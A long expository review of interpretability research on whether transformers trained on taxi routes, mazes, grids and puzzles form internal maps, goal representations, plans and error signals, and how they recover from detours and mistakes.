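The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, so a driver has about two exits at each intersection. Each training example lists an origin, a destination and a series of moves, each in one of eight compass directions, followed by an end token. The model is not given the street map, so like the open-loop agents described earlier, it has to infer the car's position from the origin and the moves so far. A forced move appears in its input like any other move, so it has the information it needs to allow for a detour.

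Vafa and colleagues built three training sets. The first contains 2.9 million shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second contains 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, which they computed after randomly lengthening the streets to imitate traffic. The third contains 91 million random walks, each starting at a random intersection and taking between 3 and 100 random legal moves. The destination of a random walk is wherever it ends.

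Without detours, all three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, meaning that every move followed a real street and the route stopped at the destination. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

In the detour test, a program replaces each of the model's moves with some fixed probability. A random detour is a legal move drawn by chance. An adversarial detour is the legal move that the model considers least likely. In both cases, the program makes sure that the destination is still within reach in fewer than 100 moves. Vafa and colleagues report these shares of valid routes:

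| Training routes | Type of detour | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
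| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The standard errors are as large as 5 percentage points, which suggests about 100 rides per figure, so the small differences mean little. The difference between the random-walk model and the other two is very large.

A single detour was probably enough to make most of the shortest-path model's rides fail. Its test routes average about 39 moves. If the program replaces 1% of moves, about 68% of rides of that length ($0.99^{39}$) contain no replacement. The model succeeded on 66% to 69% of rides, so hardly any of the rides with a replacement can have succeeded.

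The training data may explain the difference. Shortest paths contain no examples of driving on after a wrong turn, whereas random walks include many turns away from the destination. Model size and training time can't account for the difference, because the noisy-shortest-path model has the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk model and processed more tokens in total.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. When they replaced 10% of moves with other legal moves, a model trained on championship games completed at most 5% of games legally, while one trained on randomly generated games completed at least 97%.

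### Why Vafa and colleagues concluded that the maps were incoherent

In their other tests, Vafa and colleagues check whether a model's outputs are consistent with a single map. The compression test uses two different routes of equal length that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, so any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one route and check whether the model also gives every move in them at least a 1% probability after the other. The pair fails if any move falls below that threshold. The random-walk model passed for 50% of the intersections and destinations tested, and the shortest-path models passed for 10% or fewer.

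A program estimates the map that a model's routes imply. It starts with the real intersections and follows each route, adding real streets where it can. When a move has no matching street, the program adds a false one, choosing the street that lets the route continue legally for as long as possible. The map from the model trained on random walks contained streets that pointed the wrong way and streets that would need flyovers to pass over others.

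Occasional random errors in the output would not produce such a map. Vafa and colleagues showed this by randomly relabelling moves in valid routes, as often as the model made errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map" and that this caused its failures after detours. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) gave the same account to a wider audience.

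### A map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied the large random-walk model's internal activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all intersections. They call the resulting direction in activation space an intersection feature. At layer 18 of 48, they could identify the car's current intersection by finding the feature that most closely matched the model's activations. For 99.6% of intersections, this worked at least 90% of the time on new rides.

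To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers changed its apparent position. They chose rides in which the car was one move from the destination, removed the feature for its true intersection and added the feature for another intersection that was also one move away, but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the move that would have been right from the false position. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections.

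The features also contain much of the street network. Beckmann and colleagues could read the complete set of legal moves from 99.4% of them. They then inserted a feature, gave the model a move and measured which other features grew most. The feature for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets and was in the top five for 93.3%.

The model's 4,516 features for intersections overlap in its activations, an arrangement called superposition. 90% of the variation between the features fits in 244 dimensions, so activating one partly activates others. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features, so if the model confuses two of them, its next move will often be legal anyway.

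### How the model keeps its place

The model mainly updates a running estimate of its position, rather than recomputing it at every step by adding up all the moves since the origin. Beckmann and colleagues use the term "look-back window" for the earlier positions the model draws on. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, they erased the position features from all the earlier steps and then tried to read the current intersection.

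| Earlier positions left in place | Current intersection read correctly |
|---|---|
| All | 99.8% |
| Last 20 | 99.2% |
| Last 6 | 91.7% |
| Last 1 | 60.0% |
| None | 14.8% |

Erasing the information about which moves the car had made, while leaving the positions, reduced accuracy only to 99.0%.

Beckmann and colleagues call it a slip when the feature for a wrong intersection becomes the strongest. The car may still make a good move during a slip, so a slip isn't a wrong step in the sense used so far. On difficult rides, the large model slipped on 1.52% of steps, and the correct intersection's feature was the strongest again within five moves in 67.8% of cases.

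The look-back window helps with this repair. Beckmann and colleagues selected 400 slips that the model corrected on the next move and compared them with ordinary steps at the same depth and distance from the destination. When they left only the last three positions in place, the model's next position was correct in 43.5% of slip cases and 74% of ordinary ones. Repairing a slip therefore seems to depend more on older positions than ordinary tracking does. The model can repair a slip without any signal that it has made a mistake, because positions from before the slip are still correct and can outweigh the bad one.

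### The goal compass

The model also represents the direction from the car to the destination, and Beckmann and colleagues call this representation the goal compass. To find it, they sorted rides into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination, averaged the activations in each group and fitted a plane to the averages. An angle in this plane corresponds to a bearing on the map. On new rides, the angle at layer 16 differed from the true bearing by a median of 18.1 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing.

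They then steered the model by setting its compass to a chosen bearing at each move. They allowed it up to 12 legal moves and measured the direction from start to finish. This direction differed from the chosen bearing by a median of 18.1 degrees, coincidentally the same figure as before. The streets would have allowed a median error of 1 degree, so the model followed the compass only approximately.

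With the compass removed, the model could still follow the streets but was much worse at reaching its destination. Each ride had up to 128 moves and counted as a success if the car visited the destination.

| Distance to the destination | With compass | Compass removed | Random plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 moves | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| 7–11 moves | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 12–17 moves | 99% | 38% | 98% |
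| 18–32 moves | 94% | 23% | 94% |

More than 99% of the moves remained legal without the compass. The edited model is therefore a useful null model because it has the same street knowledge and mostly the same habits but little ability to steer toward the goal. It still reached most nearby destinations, so reaching one is weak evidence of steering. Some information about the goal probably survived the edit, since a car that ignored the goal would rarely reach a particular intersection 18 to 32 moves away within 128 moves.

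The compass explains how the model can recover from a detour without detecting it. After a forced move, the model updates its estimate of the car's position, and the compass points to the destination from there. The intersection feature favours legal moves, while the compass favours those that lead towards the destination. This is state feedback, except that the model estimates the state instead of observing it. The compass gives a direction rather than a planned route, and these experiments don't test whether the model also compares future moves.

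A separate feature detects arrival. Changing the destination to the car's current intersection, while holding the car's history fixed, raised the average probability of stopping from below 0.1% to 55%. The model still often drives on when the car is at its destination.

### Wandering with a destination in view

The model tends to drive past its destination because many walks in its training data pass through their eventual destination and return to it later. Beckmann and colleagues compared rides that ended at the destination with rides that passed through it early and continued. They found a direction in the activations that separates the two cases and called it the commit-to-goal feature.

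Changing this feature also changed the route before the car arrived. The researchers tested 120 pairs of intersections, 10 to 25 moves apart, with a limit of 128 moves.

| Change to the feature | Average route, relative to the shortest | Rides that ended at the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Towards commitment | 1.26 times | 88.6% |
| None | 3.72 times | 94.7% |
| Towards wandering | 4.64 times | 41.7% |

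The average route length excludes failed rides, but the edit towards commitment reduced arrivals by only six percentage points, much too small a drop to explain why the average fell by two thirds.

The unedited model's routes look much like random walks, with loops and turns away from the destination. If each wrong move lengthens the remaining route by one move, about 37% of its moves are wrong. Editing one direction in its activations reduces this to about 10%. On one-way streets, a wrong turn often adds more than one move, so the true shares may be lower. The same model could drive almost directly after the edit, so most of its wandering was not due to an inability to find the way.

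Comparison with a random walk would still show that the unedited model was steering. A car taking random legal turns would typically need thousands of moves to find one intersection among 4,580, while the model usually needs fewer than a hundred. But the model's route lengths would greatly understate how directly it can drive.

It may seem odd that training on random walks produces a goal compass at all. The explanation is probably that each training ride tells the model where the walk will end. Consider a fair walk on an unbounded line with $n$ steps left, whose end point is known to lie $k$ cells to the right. It must contain $k$ more steps to the right than to the left, and these can come in any order, so the next step is to the right with probability

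$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

With 6 cells to go, the probability that the next step is towards the destination is 55% when 60 steps remain, 80% when 10 remain and 100% when 6 remain. A model that predicts such walks well must favour steps towards the destination slightly early on and strongly near the end. The taxi model isn't given the length of a ride in advance, but no training ride has more than 100 moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that on long rides, its commitment to the goal increases late in the ride.

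### Why frequent detours still cause failures

Beckmann and colleagues repeated the adversarial detour test on 10,000 rides in which the program could override 75% of moves. The model stopped at the destination on 63.6% of rides, stopped somewhere else on 10.7%, and made an illegal move on 25.6%. Vafa and colleagues had reported a 51% success rate, but from a much smaller sample.

Repeated forcing causes trouble because the move the model gives the lowest probability nearly always leads away from the destination, so by the 60th move the car is typically still about 30 moves away. Individual forced moves do not seem to be the problem, since the strength of the correct intersection feature changed by about the same amount after a forced move as after one the model chose.

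Detours can leave the model far from its destination late in a ride, which rarely happens in training. A random training ride usually starts only 9 moves from its destination, since random walks don't get far. States at least 40 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the destination make up 0.4% of the training distribution but 32.3% of the detour test. In these states, the feature for the true intersection becomes weaker. Features for other intersections can then dominate, and the model chooses a move that would be legal at another intersection.

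The researchers induced this failure by strengthening the feature of a wrong intersection late in rides where the model had the right position. The model's preferred move became illegal in up to 48% of cases, and each of these illegal moves was legal at that wrong intersection. Random edits of the same strength caused illegal moves in at most 12% of cases.

They could also partly prevent it by adding the correct intersection feature after every move, which raised success in the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. A weak position signal is therefore one cause of the failures, but even with the added feature the model still failed on 28% of rides. In some of these, it presumably stopped in the wrong place.

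Representing the direction of the goal does little to help a model after a detour unless it also represents its own position reliably. The shortest-path models also have goal compasses, and steering them works almost as well as in the random-walk model, yet these models almost never recover from frequent detours. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a smaller random-walk model during training.

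| Training updates | Median compass error | Intersections read reliably | Success with adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 24.6° | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 19.4° | 71.1% | 29.0% |
| 45,000 | 19.1° | 97.6% | 59.5% |
| 300,000 | 18.3° | 99.6% | 77.0% |

The compass was nearly fully developed by 10,000 updates, before most of the improvement in recovery. Recovery improved along with localisation, but other abilities were improving too, so the table doesn't prove that better localisation caused all of it.

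### Two readings of the same failures

| Result for the random-walk model | Vafa and colleagues | Beckmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Its routes imply a map with impossible streets | Its map is incoherent | Its map is accurate, but it sometimes mistakes the car's place on it |
| It often treats two routes to the same intersection differently | It fails to recognise that they lead to the same state | It recognises the intersection but loses its place later, on long continuations |
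| Frequent detours cause failures | They reveal the incoherent map | They lead to unfamiliar situations in which the position signal is weak |

Beckmann and colleagues have direct evidence for their reading of the compression test. They examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and in every pair the model placed both cars at the correct intersection when the continuation began. They also kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score fell from 98% for destinations 1 to 4 moves away to 17% for those at least 61 moves away. A missing or inconsistent map would not explain why the same two routes passed with one destination and failed with another.

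This account also fits the control that Vafa and colleagues ran. Randomly relabelled moves produced a much better map than the model did, so the model's errors were not random. Making moves that belong to another intersection is also a non-random error, and it could produce strange streets even if the model's internal map were accurate.

Unfamiliar distances don't explain all of the model's errors, however, because it also makes them on ordinary routes, though less often. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed maps from 50,000 routes between origins and destinations sampled the same way as in training. More than 95% of these routes were valid, but the maps still contained false streets.

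The two teams also mean different things by having a map. For Vafa and colleagues, a model has recovered the map if the sequences it can produce are exactly the legal ones. The random-walk model doesn't meet that definition, and the later findings don't change this. Detours are a legitimate worry for anyone who wants to rely on its directions. But the experiments on its activations show that it has an accurate map and steers by its destination, so its failures are poor evidence against either.

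For the shortest-path models, the original conclusion holds up better. Beckmann and colleagues' averaging method reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on exact shortest paths. A trained probe read the model's position correctly 92.3% of the time, so the information was there. But using the probe's directions to change the model's apparent position produced the expected move only 20.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% without an edit. The model's routes are nearly always the shortest possible, but it seems to make much less use of a map than the model trained on random walks, and only the latter can find its way back after a detour.

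### Detours after a different kind of training

Other training methods can improve detour performance without changing the random-walk data. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a second task to next-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict its next internal state from its current one and the next token. This encourages it to keep a compact summary of the past that it can update one move at a time, which is roughly what tracking a car requires.

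They compared four training methods, using random detours on 75% of moves.

| Training method | Valid routes with detours | Compression score |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 85% | 0.65 |
| Several future tokens, predicted separately | 95% | 0.64 |
| Several future tokens, predicted jointly | 87% | 0.32 |
| Next internal state as well | 95% | 0.71 |

Next-latent prediction raised success by ten percentage points, but predicting several tokens separately did equally well. The compression score did not reliably predict recovery in this comparison. Joint prediction had by far the lowest score but still did slightly better after detours than ordinary next-token training.

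The 85% for ordinary training isn't directly comparable with the 74% that Vafa and colleagues reported for random detours. Teoh and colleagues used a much narrower network with 88 million parameters, trained it for six passes through the data instead of one, and tested only destinations within 50 moves instead of 100.

Beckmann and colleagues later ran the adversarial test on two of these smaller models. The one with ordinary next-token training succeeded 77.5% of the time and the one with next-latent prediction 78.5%, compared with 63.1% for the original large model. Most of the improvement therefore came from something the two smaller models share, perhaps their longer training. The model with next-latent prediction lost its place less often on difficult rides, on 0.24% of steps compared with 0.56%, but this made little difference to its success rate after adversarial detours.

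## Goals, plans and error signals inside models

Editing the Manhattan model's estimate of its position or its goal compass changed where the car went, so the model uses both to steer. In other models, researchers have found some evidence of goals, plans and signals that a past step was wrong. However, several of these studies only read the information with a probe, and some attempts to change behaviour by editing it failed.

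### Maps in small transformers

Probes could decode a map of the maze from the transformers that Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained. One attention head, a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw on, mostly selected cells connected to the current one by an open passage. This evidence was correlational. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested causation using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one of the paper's two transformers, each passage between cells had its own feature. Switching on the feature for a passage that did not exist could make the model draw its path through the wall. Switching features off was less effective.

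Spies and colleagues' other transformer used two features for each passage, one general and one specific to that passage. They think this explains why earlier attempts to edit such models along a probe's direction failed. If so, the models could have been using the map even though the edits failed.

A model can have a map without having a goal, and how it uses the map seems to depend on its training. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, on four-by-four grids. Each grid had new two-letter names for its cells, so the model had to work out the layout from a walk in its input. One copy learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. Another read a walk that visited all 16 cells exactly once, then had to give the shortest path between two of them. A third started as a copy of the second and trained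 further with random walks as the context.

To find the layer at which each model stopped relying on the list of moves, the researchers erased the activations of the earlier direction words (north, south, east and west) at one layer at a time. On loops of 4 to 12 moves, the random-walk model almost always failed when they erased the words in the early layers and always succeeded when they did so at layer 8 or later. It had apparently combined the moves into a position by layer 8. Both shortest-path models relied on the direction words throughout all 12 layers. The third model's additional training on random-walk contexts did not remove this dependence, although it raised the score on paths across a five-by-five grid from its parent's 3.6% to 78%.

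This agrees with the results from Manhattan, where the model trained on random walks also made more use of a map. However, the GPT-2 models differed in their task as well as their routes. The random-walk model was trained to predict every step of the walk, while the shortest-path models were trained only on the path they produced, not on the walk they read. This difference in training may explain the difference in algorithms.

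The random-walk model also shows how apparent error correction can arise without a goal. When it had seen only two or three steps, it tended to reverse its last move. By my calculation from the reported scores, the move back was only about 12% more probable than a typical legal alternative. Baumgartner and colleagues traced this tendency to attention heads in the first layer that look up the cell before the current one. That cell is a safe prediction because its name and direction are already in the input. The model had no destination, so none of its steps could be a mistake, although an observer who saw it step east and then back west might conclude that it had noticed and corrected one.

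### A decoded map and plan in GPT-OSS-20B

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, as it moved towards a goal on a grid. Its prompt contained the whole grid, drawn in text, and it chose one move at a time. The researchers trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations and a cell's coordinates, whether the cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small nonlinear probe was right for about 70% of cells, while a linear probe was right for only 39% on eleven-by-eleven grids.

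The decoded maps are blurred. The probe usually finds the goal, but it also labels several neighbouring cells as the goal. The most probable cell is on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on fifteen-by-fifteen grids. The probe identifies walls less reliably. After the model has written out its reasoning and is about to give its move, the map's accuracy falls from about 75% to 60%, perhaps because the model no longer needs the layout once it has chosen a move.

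Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's bad moves made sense on its own inaccurate map by comparing them with the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. They call this percentage "recovery", but it measures the share of bad moves that an inaccurate map could explain, so an agent that never got back on course after a wrong step could still score 100%.

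Results also differ greatly between easy and hard grids, which the average does not show. Density means how much of the grid the walls fill, from 0 (open floor) to 1 (a maze without loops).

| Wall density | Moves that were suboptimal on the real grid | Share of these that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 11.1% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 15.6% | 47.8% |
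| 1.0 | 33.4% | 37.4% |

Most of the mistakes happened in the dense mazes, where the decoded map explains fewer of them. If each density contributed the same number of moves, the map would explain about 51% of bad moves overall. Some of these matches must also be coincidences, because two of the four moves are often equally good on open floor, so a bad move will sometimes look optimal when the probe misplaces the goal. Repeating the calculation with maps decoded from other grids would give a useful baseline.

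The real grid also predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does. Averaged over grid sizes, 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues could reverse this order by accepting any move that was optimal for one of several candidate positions of the agent and goal, but this more lenient test would raise almost any agent's score. I think the probes show that the model represents roughly where the goal is, but they only modestly support the idea that its errors come from an incorrect map.

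To look for plans, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations at three tokens. This matters because a decoder that predicted one move at a time could use its earlier predictions to guess the later ones. The decoder's success rate falls from 7.3% for the first five moves to 3.8% for the first seven, where the $0.25^N$ baseline for random guessing is 0.006%.

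The gap between the decoder and the baseline looks very large at seven moves because the baseline falls so quickly as sequences get longer. When the decoder gets the first five moves right, it also gets the next two right about half the time, or roughly 72% per move. Long straight corridors might be enough to explain that. After the reasoning, the decoder predicts the next move better than before (66% against 41.5%), but it predicts sequences of five or more moves worse. This would fit a model whose activations first represent a rough route and then represent mainly a single move. Since the model receives a new grid after every move, it doesn't need to keep the rest of the route.

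Arghal and colleagues mostly failed to show that the model uses any of this. They ran the model on pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal stood in different places, so that the best moves differed, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always changed it when the activations came from the grid tokens or from the token just before the answer. But replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as giving the model the other grid to read, so this result is unsurprising. The study therefore found a goal location and traces of a short plan, but did not show that the model uses either one to choose its moves.

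The team also hid parts of the grid until the agent came near them. GPT-OSS-20B then retraced its steps needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen, even though it received a history of its moves. Its written reasoning was almost entirely about the best move from its current position and rarely about its past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, had the same problems, except that it didn't run into walls. We would expect this behaviour from an agent that relied on state feedback in a task where the current view isn't enough.

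### A Sokoban agent that acts on its plans

The best causal evidence of planning in an agent comes from a much smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned by trial and error and had no built-in simulator of the game. Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) would call it a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them.

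To look for plans, researchers trained probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square of the board, and from which side. The probes also predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. They had only 160 parameters each, and they performed far better on the agent's activations than on the raw board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

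The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less direct. In some examples, the arrows first traced an obvious route that was blocked and then switched to a longer one that worked. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 games. The decoded plans became steadily more accurate during the wait, as they should if the agent was still searching.

The causal test used levels with a short and a long route to the same place, where the agent normally takes the short one. At each step, the researchers added the probe's direction for "never step here" to the squares on the short route, and an arrow pointing into the long route at its first square only. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. They did the same with routes for boxes, and used random directions of similar size as a control.

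| Edited layer | Agent takes the long route | Random control | Box takes the long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, though for the agent's routes their success rate had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points between repetitions. Evidently some edits push the agent off the short route regardless of what they represent. The trained directions still did much better. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows also rearranged along the rest of the long route within a few moves, even though nobody had edited those squares. This would not happen if the edits had only a local effect, making some squares repellent and one attractive.

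Unlike a language model, this agent is recurrent. It updates its memory three times before each move and carries it over to the next, so it can extend and repair a plan over many moves. GPT-OSS-20B, as Arghal and colleagues used it, had to start again from the grid at every step. Planning may not require recurrence, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of it in a non-recurrent Sokoban network. In their examples, the agent still forms plans when walls appear and disappear during play. They did not measure how often it recovers from its own wrong steps. Many wrong steps in Sokoban cannot be recovered from, which is probably why learning to plan helps.

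### Detecting an illegal move

A planner can compute a new route from its current position without detecting that anything went wrong. Detecting the error takes a different computation, which *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail.

The task is to find a path through a network of nodes connected by one-way links. The links never form a loop, so no path returns to an earlier node. The prompt gives a starting node and a target but not the links, which the model has to learn from the paths in its training data. An error here is an illegal move, a jump between two unlinked nodes, whereas a "wrong step" has so far meant a legal move.

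The next node must be one that the current node links to and from which the target can be reached. A model can give each candidate one point for each condition it meets and pick one with two points, regardless of the previous node.

Checking the last move requires the previous node and the current node together. Suppose there are links from A to C and from B to D, but none from A to D or from B to C. Imagine a detector that gives each previous node a score $f$ and each current node a score $g$, adds them, and calls the move legal if the total exceeds some threshold. For these four moves,

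$$[f(A) + g(C)] + [f(B) + g(D)] = [f(A) + g(D)] + [f(B) + g(C)].$$

The two legal moves have the same combined score as the two illegal ones. If both legal moves were above the threshold and both illegal ones were not, the legal moves would have a higher combined score, so no choice of scores can separate the legal moves from the illegal ones. Knowing that moves often start at A and often end at C isn't enough to determine whether A leads to C.

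Feng and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single layer can do the check. An attention head looks back at the previous node and retrieves the list of nodes it links to. The feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then has one unit for each node $v$, which computes

$$\max(0,\; [\text{current node is } v] + [\text{previous node links to } v] - 1).$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the unit gives 1 only if both are true. After a move from A to C, the unit for C gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. After a move from B to C, it gives $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, and so does every other unit. A total of zero means the move was illegal. The detector needs one unit per node, and Feng and colleagues prove that no detector of this kind can work with many fewer in the worst case.

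Researchers trained small transformers to produce a special abort token after an illegal move. Half of the training examples were correct paths. The other half were legal paths followed by one illegal move and the abort token. In these, only the abort token counted towards the training loss, so the models learned to flag illegal moves without learning to make them.

Models with this training paid more attention to the previous node. In the larger models, the ratio of that attention to the attention paid to an average earlier node on the path rose from 0.88 to 2.52. To test whether this mattered, the researchers gave the models paths ending in an illegal move and changed one thing at a time.

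| Change | Probability of the abort token |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Block attention to the target | 91.1% |
| Block attention to the previous node in the main head | 8.9% |
| Block attention to the previous node in both heads | 0.8% |
| Replace the previous node so that the last move is legal | 0.1% |
| Remove the output of the feed-forward part | 0.0% |

This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give. The signal disappears when the model can't attend to earlier tokens. It also disappears when the previous node is changed to make the move legal, even though the current node and the target stay the same. Blocking attention to the target has little effect, as expected if the check doesn't depend on the goal. Units in the trained models mostly raise the abort score after an illegal move, whereas those in the proof's circuit lower it after a legal one.

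The figures in the table come only from paths whose last node could still reach the target, about 18% of the test paths. On the rest, the models still aborted with an average probability of 72% after the researchers had made the last move legal. The models had therefore also learned to flag dead ends, although nobody had labelled them. Many illegal moves in the training data happened to end in one. A legal move into a dead end is a wrong step in the usual sense, but a model can recognise it from the current node and the target alone, without comparing them with the past.

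An agent that receives only the present state, such as the network in Recursive Decoding, lacks the information to check its last move. A model that receives its whole history learns to make this check only if training encourages it and the model has enough capacity. In the networks of 500 nodes, learning to abort reduced the share of correct paths on a single attempt by about 11 percentage points in the smaller models and by less than 3 in the larger ones.

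### Starting again after an abort

Feng and colleagues used an external program that discarded an attempt whenever the model produced the abort token, then started again from the original prompt, up to 100 times. The ordinary models had the same number of attempts, and the program applied the same simple checks to their finished answers, such as whether the path ended at the target.

On the node networks, success rose from 95.0–98.3% to 98.9–99.7%, depending on network size, with less than a tenth of an extra attempt per problem. In Countdown, where the model combines three numbers to make a target, success rose from about 41% to 49%, with 3.7 attempts on average instead of 1.1. In mazes, it rose by 9.3 percentage points. The share of returned paths that crossed a wall fell from 22.5% to 13.7%, but between 20% and 23% of paths still ended in the wrong place. The abort token marks illegal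 moves, so it does not flag a legal route to the wrong cell.

The largest gain came from a pretrained language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whose success rate on a block-stacking puzzle rose from 70.4% to 93.3%. Much of that gain came from additional training, because the model with the abort token had received nine times as many updates. Compared with an ordinary model that received the same number of updates, the gain was 6.8 points.

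Starting again isn't recovery in the sense used here, since the attempt with the mistake never reaches the goal. It works because attempts take little compute and are partly random, so another one may avoid the mistake. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the detector never errs, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - p)^K$. Restarting isn't possible when a mistake can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a glass. In Countdown, Feng and colleagues also tried undoing only the flagged step and continuing from there. With the same model and a similar amount of output, this succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.5% for restarting, so keeping the good part of the attempt brought no benefit. Training on corrected mistakes, in contrast, is meant to teach the model to do the repair itself.

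### Error signals in written reasoning

Feng and colleagues' models were explicitly trained to flag errors. Language models that reason in text may develop error signals without such training, and Yuan and colleagues' probe appears at first to have found a very good one. In one model, the probe gave wrong reasoning a higher error score than correct reasoning about 95% of the time. The model's stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong answers and 4.87 for correct ones. After only the first step of the reasoning, the probe was right 79% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that read the text of that step.

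A signal that predicts failure from the first step may reflect the problem's difficulty rather than a mistake by the model. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by having four models solve the same problems several times and comparing right and wrong attempts at each problem. Wrong attempts still scored higher on average, but by much less. For the model with the 95% result, the difference was 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the probe would rank a wrong attempt above a right one at the same problem only about 65% of the time. Across the four models, this figure ranges from 54% to 69%.

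This would explain why the probe was of little use for choosing among attempts. When the same model made 12 attempts at each problem, at least one was right for 88% of the problems. Picking the attempt with the lowest error score gave 62% correct answers, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for the most common answer. So I suspect that much of the signal reflects how difficult the problem is. If so, the failure of the edits described earlier is less surprising, since removing a model's estimate of difficulty would not make the problem easier.

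Identifying an error wasn't enough to fix it either. When the researchers asked the model to retry only the problems it had got wrong, accuracy rose by one percentage point. They think the second attempt repeats the faulty computation from the first. Kumaran and colleagues report a more selective signal that predicts which of its errors a model can correct. They suggest that reasoning models have learned to use it to trigger backtracking, but this is still a hypothesis.

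Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, come closer to identifying a causal error signal. They inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four open models and let them continue. On school-level word problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family rarely corrected the mistake in their reasoning. Yet in 55% to 78% of cases, they reached a wrong result in their reasoning and then gave the right final answer.

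The researchers averaged the difference between the activations behind such answers and those from undisturbed runs, and called the result the critique vector. In one model, the words it most strongly promotes include "Wait" and "however". Adding the vector made the models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. Yuan and colleagues did not achieve effects in both directions. The vector's meaning is less clear. It could be a signal that a particular step was wrong or a general tendency to doubt the preceding text, and either would help on a test of finding mistakes.

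The models recovered from their own mistakes much less often than from inserted ones. Phan and colleagues report a silent correction rate of at most 1.9%, but that is a share of all questions, and the models reasoned through most of them correctly. Among questions where the reasoning went wrong, the final answer was right in up to 11% of cases, depending on the model and the test, compared with 55% to 78% for inserted mistakes. An inserted mistake is usually one the model would not have made, so it can conflict with the model's other computations, which are the source of the model's own mistakes. For the same reason, forced detours may overstate an agent's ability to recover if its own wrong steps come from a mistaken belief about where it is.

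### Changes of mind without words

Some models reason without writing out their steps. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, passes its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly before it answers. Its training used varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) read the answer after each of 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions, presenting each question's four options in 25 orderings.

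The model was counted as changing its mind, or backtracking, when one option led for at least three passes in a row and another then took over, led for at least three passes and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy in these cases was 34% higher than in the rest. The abandoned option was usually the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. For example, the model first favoured "fish" when asked what starfish are classified as, then moved to "echinoderm".

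The new answer was correct in 52% of the changes of mind. The 34% is more likely a relative difference than a difference in percentage points. A relative difference would mean that accuracy without a change of mind was about 39%, while a difference of 34 percentage points would mean it was 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options.

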